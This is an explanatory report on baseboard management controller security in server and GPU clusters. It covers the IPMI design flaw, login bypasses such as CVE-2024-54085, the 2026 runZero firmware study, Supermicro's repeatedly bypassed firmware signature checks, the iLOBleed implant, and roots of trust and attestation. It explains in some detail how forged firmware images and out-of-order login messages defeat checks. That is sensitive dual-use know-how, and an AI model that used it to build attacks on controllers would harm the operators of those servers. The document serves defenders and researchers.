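The flaw is in the specification, so a program that follows the standard has it. Most security flaws are mistakes in a program, which the manufacturer can correct without changing how the program communicates with others. If a manufacturer removed the authentication code from the second message, customers' management tools that follow the standard would reject the reply and fail to log in, because they have to check the code before they continue. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support article, calls the flaw "an inherent problem with the specification". OpenBMC, an open-source firmware, computes the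 same reply, so it has the flaw too.

A proper fix would need a new version of IPMI and updates to both the controllers and the software that talks to them. Reversing the login order so that the administrator's side goes first would let a fake controller collect codes from administrators instead. Farmer's *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* notes that the last specification came out in 2015 and that some manufacturers have since added their own methods to avoid the leak. He knew of none that had published how its method works, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the methods are sound.

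Redfish sends the password over an encrypted connection, which avoids the problem only if IPMI is turned off. According to ACM Queue's *Opening up the baseboard management controller* (2019), the designers of IPMI assumed that management networks would be separate and trusted. An operator who keeps IPMI running has to keep the management network that way, and use long random passwords in case the isolation fails.

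## Software flaws that let an intruder in without a password

A strong password protects a controller only if the controller's software requires it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws that let an intruder bypass the password in several of the main firmware families. Attackers are known to have used one of these flaws, CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC.

### The flaw in MegaRAC

Administrators send Redfish requests to a controller over the management network and have to log in. Software on the host can also send requests, over an internal connection called the Redfish Host Interface, and MegaRAC accepted these without the usual login. To tell the two apart, the affected versions relied on information in the request, which the sender writes, when they should have checked which connection the request arrived on. An intruder on the network could therefore label a request as coming from inside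 the server, and the Redfish service would let it through.

Moore gives the flaw's severity as 10.0 out of 10. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the flaw became public on 11 March 2025 and affects MegaRAC SPx 12 before the fix in 12.7 and MegaRAC SPx 13 before the fix in 13.5.

The security company Eclypsium found this flaw. Its report *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* presents the finding as the third part of a series on AMI's firmware. The first part, in 2022, included a way to run code through Redfish and a default login with full rights. According to Eclypsium's history of the subject, the second, in 2023, included a login bypass that also relied on false information in a request's header. AMI had therefore already fixed one such mistake in the same interface, but a similar one remained for almost two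 more years.

An intruder needs only a simple web request to use the 2025 flaw. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a June 2025 news report, notes that Eclypsium's disclosure came with demonstration code that created an administrator account on the controller. SecurityWeek adds that an intruder could damage components by changing their voltage, or make servers restart endlessly by sending commands to every controller on the same network segment. NVIDIA's cluster design puts a few hundred controllers in one subnet, so the restart attack could stop several racks at once.

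### How a fix reaches a server

AMI's fixes go first to server makers, who add them to their own firmware, test it on each model and publish an update. The operator then has to notice the update and install it on every machine. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* names more than a dozen companies that use MegaRAC in their products, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte, Quanta and NVIDIA. Each has its own release schedule, and by late June 2025 only some of the affected makers had published a fix.

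This delay helps attackers, because Eclypsium's demonstration code was available from the day of the disclosure, when many operators had no update to install. The affected version numbers are AMI's, and a server maker may number its releases differently, so an operator can't always tell from the displayed version whether a controller has the fix. In a mixed cluster, someone has to look up each model in its maker's advisories.

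At the time of the disclosure, Eclypsium found more than 1,000 MegaRAC controllers on the public internet. Certainly many more were on private networks, open to anyone who had got onto the management network.

### What is known about the attacks

On 25 June 2025, 15 weeks after the disclosure, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. US federal agencies then had three weeks to apply the maker's fix or, if there was none, stop using the product. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the deadline as 16 July.

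It was the first flaw in a baseboard management controller to enter the catalogue. Eclypsium's staff said in a podcast that they had searched the whole list for terms such as "BMC" and "Redfish" and found no earlier entry. That search could miss a flaw filed only under a brand name such as iLO, but Moore also calls this one the first. Attackers had already used other controller flaws. Moore describes a 2017 flaw in HPE's iLO as the most exploited iLO bug, and lists JungleSec, a 2018 ransomware campaign, among earlier intrusions through controllers.

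Little else about the 2025 attacks is public. CISA lists a flaw after validating reports from outside parties, so the listing is good evidence that someone used the flaw against a real target. But CISA has not published who the attackers were, whom they attacked, how often they succeeded or what they did afterwards. Eclypsium has named several groups as plausible suspects, but based only on their past behaviour. No public evidence connects the attacks to a GPU cluster or to the theft of a model.

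### Moore's search through 40 makers' firmware

In July 2026, Moore and his colleagues at runZero, the security company he co-founded, searched for flaws across the industry, collecting 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. They presented the results at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in August. Moore reported 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 makers, of which the team rated nine critical and 14 high. They had drafted 35 advisories for eight makers and reserved 35 CVE identifiers.

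The headline number also includes flaws in devices other than baseboard management controllers. H3C and Dell had 12 findings each, but Lantronix, better known for serial console servers, had 11, and Eaton, better known for power equipment, had nine. Such devices often sit on the same management network, so their flaws matter to the same operators. In *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane*, Cerne (2026) gives an example from November 2026. He took over an Opengear console server without logging in, and from it he could reach every device connected to its serial ports. Opengear has released a fix.

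Most of the 123 findings are useful only to someone who already has a valid login. The exceptions are four chains of flaws, in three makers' software, that give an intruder an Administrator session without a password. With that session, the intruder can also use the flaws that require a login. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* covers one such flaw from outside Moore's project, which the internal attack-testing team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, found in Supermicro's firmware. An administrator could make the controller run any command by putting special characters into its email settings. This alone gives an administrator only a little more power, but an outsider who has bypassed the login can use it to take over the controller's operating system.

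By chaining flaws, Moore's team usually gained administrator rights or full control of the controller's software. Replacing the firmware was harder, and taking over the host was harder still. The team tracked these steps on platforms including recent Supermicro boards, Dell's iDRAC 10 and NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card.

The team found the flaws by unpacking the firmware, translating the machine code into readable code, and running what it could in emulation, with ordinary computers imitating the controller's hardware. Six complete firmware images from four makers started up on an emulated controller board, and these yielded two login bypasses. The team also tested on nine physical servers from two makers. The findings involve 31 makers, so many findings rest on analysis or emulation and still need a test on the real device.

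### What the language models did

The project relied heavily on language models. Between 1 July and 2 August, they processed 38 billion tokens (word fragments) over 206 working sessions. The models wrote 161 million of these tokens, about 0.4 percent. Almost all the rest was stored context that they repeatedly reread as they worked.

Half of the tokens went into measuring how many devices were exposed. Finding and exploiting the flaws apparently took far fewer, with 5 percent used for unpacking and analysing the firmware and 6 percent for developing exploits. These shares are approximate because Moore's team classified whole sessions by their main purpose.

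Moore also compared eight models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, on a single piece of HPE's iLO 4 firmware. The team had a list of 12 issues in that code and checked each one line by line. All eight models reported six of the issues. Three models found an error in how the code handles the length of very short messages, and only one noticed that the controller never ties a session to the network address that opened it. The team used agreement between models to filter out false findings, since a finding is more likely to be real when several models report it. But a strict majority vote would have discarded several true findings, including the missing address check, which proved important.

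People then had to sort the results, which at one point included 620 open leads. The team removed 210 because it had already confirmed them or because they belonged to known types, such as default passwords, shared keys and flaws with an existing CVE number. Two days later, a recount showed 313 leads under active tracking, 273 of which the team could not yet settle. Moore warns that the counts come from different dates and can't be subtracted from one another. The counts are based on 396 write-ups of experiments, most of which failed to confirm the suspected flaw.

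Moore describes five suspected flaws that the team later refuted. In one, the session numbers of a web interface looked predictable, but the code drew them from a hardware random number generator. Three of the five had reached a draft advisory, and the team had sent two to a manufacturer, with caveats. According to Moore's DEF CON slides, 14 of 24 analysis runs on HPE's firmware also ran out of memory but still reported success.

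An attacker would need to do much less of this checking than a researcher, who has to decide whether each of several hundred leads is real, rate it and explain it to a manufacturer. The attacker can stop at the first lead that works. Most firmware updates are free to download, and some of the models in Moore's comparison were publicly available. It would be prudent to assume that other groups have done similar work without publishing it.

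### Login steps accepted out of order

Moore sorts the flaws into seven classes. The most serious for IPMI involve the order of its login messages. The administrator's software and the controller exchange four messages, and the third should contain proof that the sender knows the password. Each message is valid only at its own point in the exchange, so the controller must track each session's progress and reject any message that arrives early, late or twice.

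Several makers' firmware doesn't do this reliably. In one case, the controller evaluates the third message even if the first never arrived. The first message names the account, so without it the controller has no password to check against. It should refuse the login, but instead it compares the proof with whatever is in its memory. CVE-2026-65219 is a flaw of this type, in which the controller computes the expected answer from a key it never properly set.

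In CVE-2026-65206, two parts of the program interpret the same request differently when a session is negotiated. One part checks that the session will use a real authentication method, and the check passes. The other part, which stores the choice, records that the session needs no authentication, so the controller never requires a password.

CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 affect sessions that are already open. The controller should assign a session to an account only once, before the login completes, but the flawed code accepts a new assignment later. A session can therefore switch to another account or gain privileges after the password check. Moore's team also found code that fails to limit a session to its account's privileges when the request contains an unexpected value, which lets a low-level user become an administrator.

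Firmware can pass the usual tests and still let in an intruder who sends messages out of order, because ordinary management software always sends them in the right order. Finding these flaws requires deliberately testing wrong sequences. A long password doesn't protect against them, since the controller never checks whether the intruder knows it.

### Protection that the sender can switch off

After login, IPMI 2.0 can encrypt each message and attach a code that proves nobody has altered it. The two sides agree on this when they open the session. Two markers in each message show whether it is encrypted and whether it carries a code.

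The controller should compare those markers with the agreement and reject a message that lacks the agreed protection. Moore found that controllers running firmware from three makers read only the markers. If a message is marked as unprotected, these controllers skip both checks and carry out the command, so the sender decides whether the message is verified. CVE-2026-65205 and CVE-2026-65216 are flaws of this kind.

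An intruder can use this to insert commands into a session that somebody else has opened, and the commands run with that person's rights. The intruder needs the session's number, which every message carries unencrypted. For two of the three makers' controllers, the intruder must watch the traffic between the administrator and the controller to get it. The third maker's firmware assigns session numbers in a regular sequence (CVE-2026-65217), so an intruder can predict them from elsewhere on the network. The controllers also don't check whether a message comes from the address that opened the session, a problem that only one of the eight models detected.

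The attack works only while a login session is open. This requirement offers little protection in a large cluster, because monitoring software may keep sessions open around the clock to read temperatures and fan speeds. If the software uses an administrator account, a command inserted by the attacker runs with administrator rights. An account that can only read sensors would limit the damage. Moore found session numbers that were predictable or never changed on 15.9 percent of the devices in his internet scan and 22.4 percent of those in his internal sample.

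### Keys shared across a product line

If a manufacturer builds a secret key into its firmware, anyone who downloads the firmware can get the key, so it doesn't protect the device. The makers should have had each device generate its own key.

Huawei's controller firmware came with a default key for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring and configuring network equipment. The key belongs to an administrator account and lets anyone who has it restart the system or upgrade the firmware. Resetting the account's password leaves the key in place, so it would still work even after an operator changed every password on the machine. Moore rates the risk as high.

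AMI's firmware contained a private key for signing certificates. Redfish can let programs log in with a certificate instead of a password, and the controller accepts any certificate signed by an authority it trusts. Someone who extracts the authority's key from the firmware can sign their own certificate and log in. This flaw was known before Moore's project. His scan found 13,669 devices with a private key that anyone could obtain from published firmware.

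A fixed key can also undermine the IPMI login. Moore found that Supermicro's and OpenBMC's code sometimes checks the third login message against a constant that is the same in every copy of the firmware, so anyone who has read the firmware can pass the check. Dell's iDRAC 10 had a less serious flaw. It still contained a spare encryption key that a programmer had marked for removal before release.

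### Lengths that nobody checked

Controllers receive data of varying length, such as a username, a web request or a firmware file. A program usually reserves a fixed amount of memory for each item and has to check that the incoming data fits. If it doesn't check, data that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully may be able to take control of the program.

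The SSH service in HPE's iLO 4, which administrators use for text-based remote login, checked the length stated by the sender against a limit, but first added a small amount to it. If the stated length was extremely large, the result no longer fitted the number type the program used and became negative, so it passed the check. All this happened before login. On a test server, Moore's team used the error to obtain the controller's factory password and then logged in with it. The iLO 4 belongs to server generations from the 2010s, so an operator is more likely to find one in an old storage or management server than in a new GPU rack.

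The Opengear flaw was the same general type of error, in web server code that reads uploaded forms. Moore lists another in software that reads firmware updates. That code relies on the lengths given in the update file before it checks the file's signature, so a malicious file can do damage before the controller would reject it.

Network cards, power supplies and GPU boards also send the controller details about themselves over an internal connection, and each report includes its own length. Moore found that controllers accept these lengths too without enough checking. An attacker would first need a compromised component inside the server, such as a counterfeit part or a network card with flawed firmware. This attack is harder than one over the network, but a GPU server has more components that could be compromised than an ordinary server.

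Turning off IPMI removes many of these flaws, but not all. Moore lists five flaws in Redfish and related web services. One lets an intruder run commands with full rights on the controller without logging in. The other four require some kind of login.

### How many devices are open

Moore's team built a scanner that recognises management devices and checks them for known flaws without changing their settings. They ran it on the public internet and a sample of company networks, then compared the share of devices an intruder could enter using flaws known before the project with the share an intruder could enter using flaws known after it.

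| Devices open without a password | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| With previously known flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| With the new flaws as well | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The number of devices known to be open rose almost twelvefold on the internet and three-and-a-half-fold inside companies. About one month of research had revealed weaknesses that were years old.

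The internet percentages are too low because about 22 percent of the devices that answered are decoys, which the scanner includes in the total but does not test. Without them, the share of open devices on the internet would be about 29 percent, nearly the same as in the internal sample.

The counts also vary between Moore's own slides. One gives 126,151 internet devices and another 125,430, and the number that answered IPMI is 40,634 on one slide and 50,945 on another. The DEF CON version of the talk reports an increase from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent internally, counting default and weak passwords as well. That broader definition should produce an internet figure above 22.9 percent, so the two talks must have used different data or rules. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives different totals again,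 with 86,000 controllers on the internet and 120,000 devices on internal networks. These differences are too small to change the conclusion that between a fifth and a third of the devices were open.

These figures exclude controllers whose only weakness is that IPMI sends a password hash before login. In the internal sample, 47.4 percent of devices sent this hash. Many of them probably also have one of the new flaws, so the two percentages can't be added.

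Kerner (2026) reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that the internal sample comes from runZero's customers. Companies that pay for a tool to find forgotten devices may be more careful than average, or they may have bought it because their networks were disorganized. Neither sample shows how a typical GPU cluster would fare. But Kerner also reports that some of the exposed controllers belonged to servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs, and that their web login required no password.

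### The OpenBMC disclosure and the missing patches

runZero held back the technical details of many flaws while manufacturers worked on fixes. Its notice names eight affected families: OpenBMC, Supermicro's IPMI firmware, HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC, AMI's MegaRAC, H3C's HDM, and products from Raritan and Fujitsu. At DEF CON, Moore left out the part of his talk that explained the flaws, for the same reason.

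On 15 September 2026, Moore's company published findings about OpenBMC, including critical flaws that bypass the login and others that let users raise their privileges. Many manufacturers build on OpenBMC, so the flaws may affect a wide range of new machines. A product may be unaffected if its manufacturer replaced or disabled the IPMI component, but operators have no easy way to know whether that is the case until the manufacturer tells them.

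In August, Kerner described the flaws as largely unpatched. Fixes and details have been coming out one at a time as disclosure deadlines expire, so no single update closes them all. runZero advises operators to follow each maker's advisories and, in the meantime, to let only trusted addresses reach the controllers.

A published fix can also take years to reach the controllers that need it, and until then an old flaw serves an intruder as well as a new one. During the project, the researchers found a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 controller that gave a user full rights over it. The flaw already had a CVE number from 2024 (todb, 2026, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*). "N-day" is the industry's term for a flaw that is already public, as opposed to a "zero-day", which the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

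### Cisco's password-change flaw

In 2026, Cisco fixed a login bypass in the Integrated Management Controller, the controller firmware it writes itself. The flaw, CVE-2026-20093, is in the function for changing a password, according to *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team. The function handled requests incorrectly, so someone without a login could use it to get administrator access over the network. BeyondMachines' *Critical Cisco IMC Authentication Bypass Allows Remote Administrative Takeover* gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

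The flaw affected several of Cisco's server lines and many Cisco appliances built on ordinary servers. An operator may not realize that a network appliance has a baseboard management controller, and could easily leave it off the patching list. When Cisco released the fix, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

### Open and proprietary firmware

The argument for open-source firmware such as OpenBMC is that anyone can inspect it. In 2021, Google's security researchers inspected it and found that specially made IPMI messages could bypass the login and give an attacker full control. Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296* records the flaw in version 2.9, and Moore gives its severity as 10.0. The project fixed it in five changes that anyone can still read. With proprietary firmware, customers usually have to trust the maker's claim that a fix is complete.

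But publicly available code does not always get inspected. According to Moore, the flaw Google discovered was the only one published in the IPMI protocol layer between 2013 and his own project. It resulted partly from the same mistake as the 2026 flaws, in which the controller lets the sender decide whether to apply protection. Similar errors remained in publicly available code for five years after Google's report.

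Secrecy does little to protect proprietary firmware. Moore's team unpacked complete file systems from 33 of the 40 makers with standard tools and no secret keys, and analysed HPE's firmware with a custom method. AMI's source code leaked in 2021 after a ransomware group broke into another company. The key for some older Huawei firmware is inside a security chip on the board, which kept out researchers as well as attackers. Language models further weaken the argument for secrecy because they make it much easier to understand a program without its source code.

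Shared defects are a better argument against OpenBMC, but MegaRAC has them too, and AMI's customers had to rely on outsiders such as Eclypsium and NVIDIA to audit it. Writing separate firmware doesn't guarantee different flaws. Three teams independently made the error that lets a sender switch off protection, and Cisco introduced a login bypass in its own code.

The two models differ most in how an operator gets a fix. A company that builds its own firmware from OpenBMC can apply a fix the day the project publishes it. A company that buys finished servers has to wait for the maker, as with MegaRAC, and attackers can meanwhile use the public fix to locate the flaw. Exein, which sells software to block such attacks before a patch arrives, describes two makers that shipped the same OpenBMC fix at very different times. Makers also number and package these fixes themselves. IBM's *This Power System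 update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* covers an OpenBMC flaw that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. IBM's customers get the fix by installing a specific IBM firmware release.

OpenBMC is therefore probably the safer choice for a large AI company with firmware engineers, provided that those engineers review the code and ship fixes quickly. A smaller operator benefits much less from it. Before buying, a smaller operator can ask each supplier how many days it took to turn each of the last few fixes from AMI or OpenBMC into an update that customers could install.

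## Forged firmware, persistence and roots of trust

An intruder with administrator access to a controller can lose it when the operator changes the passwords or installs a fix. To keep access, the intruder has to alter something that survives both, and the controller's own firmware is the best place. Manufacturers try to prevent this by signing their updates. Supermicro needed three attempts, from January 2025 to January 2026, to build a signature check that a forged image could not pass.

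### How a controller checks an update

The maker of a firmware image runs the finished image through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short value that changes if the data changes. The maker then signs that value with a private key that it keeps secret. The controller has the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. When an image arrives, the controller computes its hash and uses the public key to check that the maker signed that value.

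The public key used to check a firmware image must be stored where an uploader can't change it. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), an analysis by the firmware security company Binarly, reports that on Supermicro's boards the key is part of the firmware already running on the controller. The new image supplies only its contents and its signature. Moore found one maker whose firmware reads the public key from a file that users can upload. An intruder can replace that key with their own, sign a forged image and pass the check.

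The controller also needs to know which bytes to hash. An image usually has some areas that the maker doesn't sign, such as space for settings that differ from machine to machine, so the check works from a list of signed regions. The list can be a fixed part of the installed firmware, as on Supermicro's X12STL-F board. On many other Supermicro boards, the controller reads the list from a table inside the uploaded image. It then computes:

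hash = SHA-512(R₁ | R₂ | … | Rₙ)

R₁ to Rₙ are the contents of the regions that the table marks as signed, joined end to end and hashed with SHA-512. The formula doesn't include the regions' positions in the image, so the same contents produce the same hash wherever they are. But position affects what runs, because the controller starts by running whatever it finds in the usual place.

### A table supplied by the uploader

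Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team found CVE-2024-10237, a flaw in how Supermicro's controllers check firmware images, and Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) explains that the controller searched the image for a table giving the locations of the signed contents and used the first one it found. An intruder could put a forged table ahead of the genuine one, move Supermicro's signed contents into unused space and point the forged table to them.

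The invented image below shows the logic in five blocks.

| Block | Genuine image | Forged image | Hashed in the forged image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Startup program | Startup program | Yes |
| 2 | Table | Forged table | No |
| 3 | Operating system | Intruder's operating system | No |
| 4 | Empty | Original table | Yes |
| 5 | Empty | Original operating system | Yes |

In both images, the controller hashes the startup program, the original table and the original operating system, in that order. The hashes are identical, so the maker's signature is valid for both. But the controller runs the operating system in block 3. In the forged image, that system is the intruder's, because the controller hashes the original table but no longer follows it.

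Binarly tested such an image on an emulated controller, and the program Binarly had put in it ran at startup. The attack requires administrator rights on the controller or on the host's operating system. Someone with those rights can already do a lot of damage, but a forged image makes their access permanent. An intruder could also trick a legitimate administrator into installing the image.

Supermicro's advisory covers boards from several generations, including the X13DEM, the model in the two rented GPU servers whose factory passwords Lava recovered. Binarly's scan found hundreds of affected products. The advisory also covers two memory errors in the code that verifies firmware images. That code copied data from the uploaded file without checking the data's size, so a malicious file could take over the controller during verification. Supermicro knew of no attacks that used any of these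 flaws.

### Three rounds of fixes

Supermicro's first fix required regions in the table to start at approved positions and allowed only certain regions to be marked as signed. This stopped the original forgery, but the controller still used the first table it found. Binarly's researchers packed all of Supermicro's signed contents together in one place and wrote a table with a single entry that covered them and had an approved name and position. They could then put their own program where the startup program was usually stored. Supermicro disclosed this bypass, CVE-2025-7937, in September 2025.

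It disclosed CVE-2025-6198 at the same time, a flaw in boards such as the X13SEM-F, which use a different version of the check. In that version, the table has a fixed position and the verification code runs in an environment isolated from the controller's main operating system. Both are better choices, but the code still accepted any entries in the table. The researchers changed a few hundred bytes in the kernel, the core of that operating system, and saved the original bytes in unused space. Their table then listed the kernel in three pieces, with the saved bytes as the middle piece, so the hash still matched.

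The next fix for both types of board required the table to be at its fixed position and at least one entry to cover that position, apparently to ensure that the hash included the table. But the code didn't check that the entry covered the whole table. On the X12STW-F, the researchers added a one-byte entry at the required position and marked it as unsigned, which satisfied the rule and kept the forged table out of the hash. The update had also removed the January restrictions, so they could again place the original contents anywhere. On the X13SEM-F, where every listed region counts as signed, they split the table's entry in two and left only one byte at the required position. Supermicro assigned these bypasses CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

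Binarly reported the second of these on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Fixes for both came out in January 2026. The severity score is 7.2 out of 10, lowered by the requirement for administrator rights. CISA's January 2026 assessment, included in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (the official record for CVE-2025-12006), lists no known exploitation but a "total" technical impact.

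Ivanov (2026) reviewed the final code in *Have you patched?* and concluded that it closes the gap. On the X12 board, the table's entry for itself must now give the fixed position and the table's full size, and mark the table as signed. The hash therefore always covers the table that the controller follows, so changing any entry invalidates the signature. The other regions must also start at approved positions. On the X13 board, entries may start only at the beginning of the image or at the location of the signature. An intruder can still move the original contents elsewhere, but can no longer add an entry for the new location.

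The two failed fixes mostly blocked particular layouts of the image, and Binarly found another layout each time. The final version requires the signature to cover the table that defines which parts of the image are signed, which earlier versions did not require. Supermicro took more than a year and three full release cycles to get there. An operator who installed the January 2025 update and assumed the problem was fixed remained exposed for a year.

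### What Binarly still objects to

Supermicro signs the repaired firmware with the same private key as before, so older, vulnerable images still have valid signatures. The new code rejects them only because their regions start at positions it no longer permits, which is partly a side effect of a changed layout. Binarly tried to install old versions and failed, so this works for now. Before the last fix, the X13SEM-F accepted downgrades to earlier releases. With a new key, the controller could reject every old image by its signature alone.

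*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft NIST standard, notes that an updatable key store lets a maker recover from a stolen signing key but may also be easier to tamper with. The draft therefore requires any change to the stored keys to pass the same kind of signature check as a firmware update, unless someone at the machine authorises it.

Binarly also objects to where the new check runs. On the X13SEM-F, the old check was in the isolated environment, out of reach of the controller's main operating system. Supermicro added the new one to an ordinary software library inside that operating system, and Ivanov could find no clear reason for that choice. An intruder with full rights on the operating system could potentially skip the new check. Moore's team gained such rights on several makers' controllers by chaining flaws, so this is a realistic starting point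 for a capable attacker. The fix should still stop someone who has only an administrator's login.

Other makers use even weaker checks. Moore describes one maker whose update format appears to have only a checksum, a short value that detects accidental damage. Computing a checksum takes no secret key, so anyone can produce a correct one for a forged file.

An intruder may be able to stay on a controller without forging firmware. Controllers can save their settings to a file and restore them later, which helps when an operator replaces a motherboard. Moore found that in about four generations of one maker's products, the restore function accepts an unsigned file and can place a program where the controller runs it at every start (CVE-2026-65221). The program isn't part of the firmware, so a firmware signature check doesn't cover it, and resetting the controller doesn't remove it. Moore rates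 the flaw as medium, but it lets an intruder stay about as effectively as forged firmware would.

### Why an implant survives a clean-up

After a break-in, administrators usually wipe the host's disks and reinstall the operating system, or replace the disks if they are very cautious. Neither step changes the controller's flash chip, which holds its firmware, settings and user accounts. When the clean host first starts, the compromised controller is already running and can interfere with it again. On rented servers, an implant could also remain after the customer who planted it has left.

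Updating a compromised controller's firmware may not remove the intruder's code, because the installed firmware, which the intruder has altered, carries out the update.

iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's iLO 4 controllers, is the documented case. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published its analysis in December 2021, and The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* describes the implant as the first of its kind. Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which someone hid inside the controllers of Iranian organisations' servers. The implant was disguised as one of the firmware's normal modules. Its operators set it to wipe the host's disks repeatedly, at intervals, so a server that had been carefully rebuilt would lose its data again.

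When an administrator tried to upgrade the controller, iLOBleed blocked the installation and displayed a fake one. According to Amnpardaz's report, which SecurityWeek quotes, the messages and logs were all correct, and the implant even copied the new version number to where an administrator would look for it. The login page revealed the implant because HPE had changed the page's design between versions. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's picture of an infected controller that displays version 2.55 on the page design of version 2.30. The intrusion would have been much harder to notice if the intruder had also copied the new design.

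The attackers' identity and method of entry are unknown. They may have used old flaws in the controller's network services, or gone through the host, where administrator rights are enough to reach the controller even if its network cable is unplugged. Amnpardaz considered it a mistake to use such an expensive tool to destroy data, because destruction attracts attention. An attacker who wanted to copy files quietly would have no reason to destroy data.

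HPE's support staff told a customer that the company had patched the flaw in 2017 and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. The customer posted this reply in an HPE forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), where a member of Amnpardaz's team answered that patched servers were still at risk. An implant already on the controller would fake the patch's installation. An attacker could also return a patched controller to a vulnerable version, infect it and upgrade it again. The iLO 5 had a setting that blocked downgrades, but HPE left it off by default, and older models lacked it. Amnpardaz had seen attacks on fully patched servers of several generations, though it had found the persistent implant only in the iLO 4.

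HPE's signature checks had failed before. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (Black Hat, 2021) lists two flaws with 2018 CVE numbers, one that allowed a bypass of the signature check on updates and another that allowed a bypass of the iLO 5's check at startup.

The iLO 4 is old, but many are still running. In 2026, Moore collected administrator password hashes from 7,816 iLO 4 controllers, more than from the iLO 5 and iLO 6 combined.

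### An independent root of trust

A root of trust is a component that is assumed to be correct and that checks other firmware before that firmware runs. To be useful against something like iLOBleed, it has to be independent of the firmware it checks. Regenscheid's draft requires roots of trust to be either unchangeable or specially protected, and out of reach of the host's operating system. Anything from software on the host counts as untrusted.

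*Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* describes putting the root of trust in either a processor's built-in code or an add-on chip. Many customers prefer the add-on chip because the built-in code covers a limited part of the machine. In a common arrangement, the chip has its own access to the controller's flash memory. When the power comes on, the chip keeps the controller from starting until it has verified the flash contents.

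The root usually checks only the startup program. That program must then check the kernel, and the kernel must check the remaining files, forming a chain of trust. If every link works, the chain proves that everything the controller has just started has a valid signature from its maker. A check at update time proves much less, because an intruder may have another way to write to the flash. Binarly demonstrated this on the X12STL-F, the board with the safely fixed list of regions, by using a programming device connected to the flash chip to write unsigned firmware, which the controller ran. The board's AST2600 chip supports a root of trust, but Supermicro had not enabled it on that product.

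If the check fails, the server needs something else to run. The NIST guidelines, finalised in May 2018 as SP 800-193, treat recovery as a separate task. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) lists three tasks: protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from attacks. A device can recover by restoring a spare copy of its firmware from separate storage, either automatically or on an administrator's instruction.

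Automatic recovery makes sense in a GPU cluster because one attack could damage hundreds of controllers, and a technician with a programming device might need days to repair them. The 2017 draft describes two dangers. Restoring the firmware may destroy evidence of how the intruder got in, so the device should keep a copy of the damaged version where practical. The spare copy may also have the flaw the intruder used, in which case the attack and recovery can repeat indefinitely, so operators have to keep the spare copy up to date as well.

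The draft also lets a person who is physically at the machine bypass the signed update process when a device won't accept a signed update. Using a remote console doesn't count as physical presence. This matters particularly for baseboard management controllers because they provide the remote console, so an intruder who controls one could enter any keystroke the procedure required.

### Attestation

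A root of trust protects one machine and normally doesn't report its results outside that machine. With attestation, the device also produces a signed report for the operator. It hashes each piece of firmware before running it and stores the hashes, called measurements, where the firmware can't later alter them. The operator can compare the reported measurements with a list of approved versions and keep a server out of the cluster if they don't match.

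The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, which also maintains Redfish, standardises this exchange. The verifier requests the device's certificate, checks that it traces back to the maker, and then sends a new random number. The device returns its measurements and signs them together with that number, using a private key that should never leave the chip. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't change the firmware and then pass the check by replaying a valid report recorded earlier.

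Inside a server, the baseboard management controller can also use SPDM to check network cards, GPUs and power supplies. Moore notes that without such a protocol, the controller accepts any component connected to the internal management bus.

It is safer for an operator to collect the GPUs' signed reports and verify them on a different machine, rather than have the controller check them and pass on only a verdict. A compromised controller can falsely report that the GPUs passed, but it can't forge their signatures. The operator also has to know which key belongs to which server. Otherwise a compromised device could forward the request to a healthy one and return the healthy device's answer.

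Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that measures firmware and signs the measurements. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it so that makers of processors, GPUs and other data-center chips could build in the same root of trust instead of each designing their own in secret. Permanent code in the Caliptra block runs first, measures the next firmware before it starts, and derives the signing key from that measurement and a secret unique to the chip. If someone changes the firmware, the chip derives a different key and can't sign as the original version.

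Because Caliptra's design is public, outsiders can examine it for errors. But an operator can't add a Caliptra block to an installed server, because the block is part of the silicon. It also proves the state of only the chip that contains it, so a rack with Caliptra in its GPUs could still have unchecked firmware in its power shelves.

Open designs for protecting a whole server are less complete. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a specification for an open root of trust, summarises the NIST guidelines, but its chapters on recovering the root of trust and the connected devices contain only "TBD".

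### What signatures and roots of trust can't show

A valid signature proves that the manufacturer released the firmware, but manufacturers release firmware with flaws. Every MegaRAC controller compromised through CVE-2024-54085 could have been running genuine, signed firmware from AMI's customers. A root of trust would have allowed that firmware to start, and attestation would have correctly reported its version. The report would have helped only if the operator had already removed that version from the approved list.

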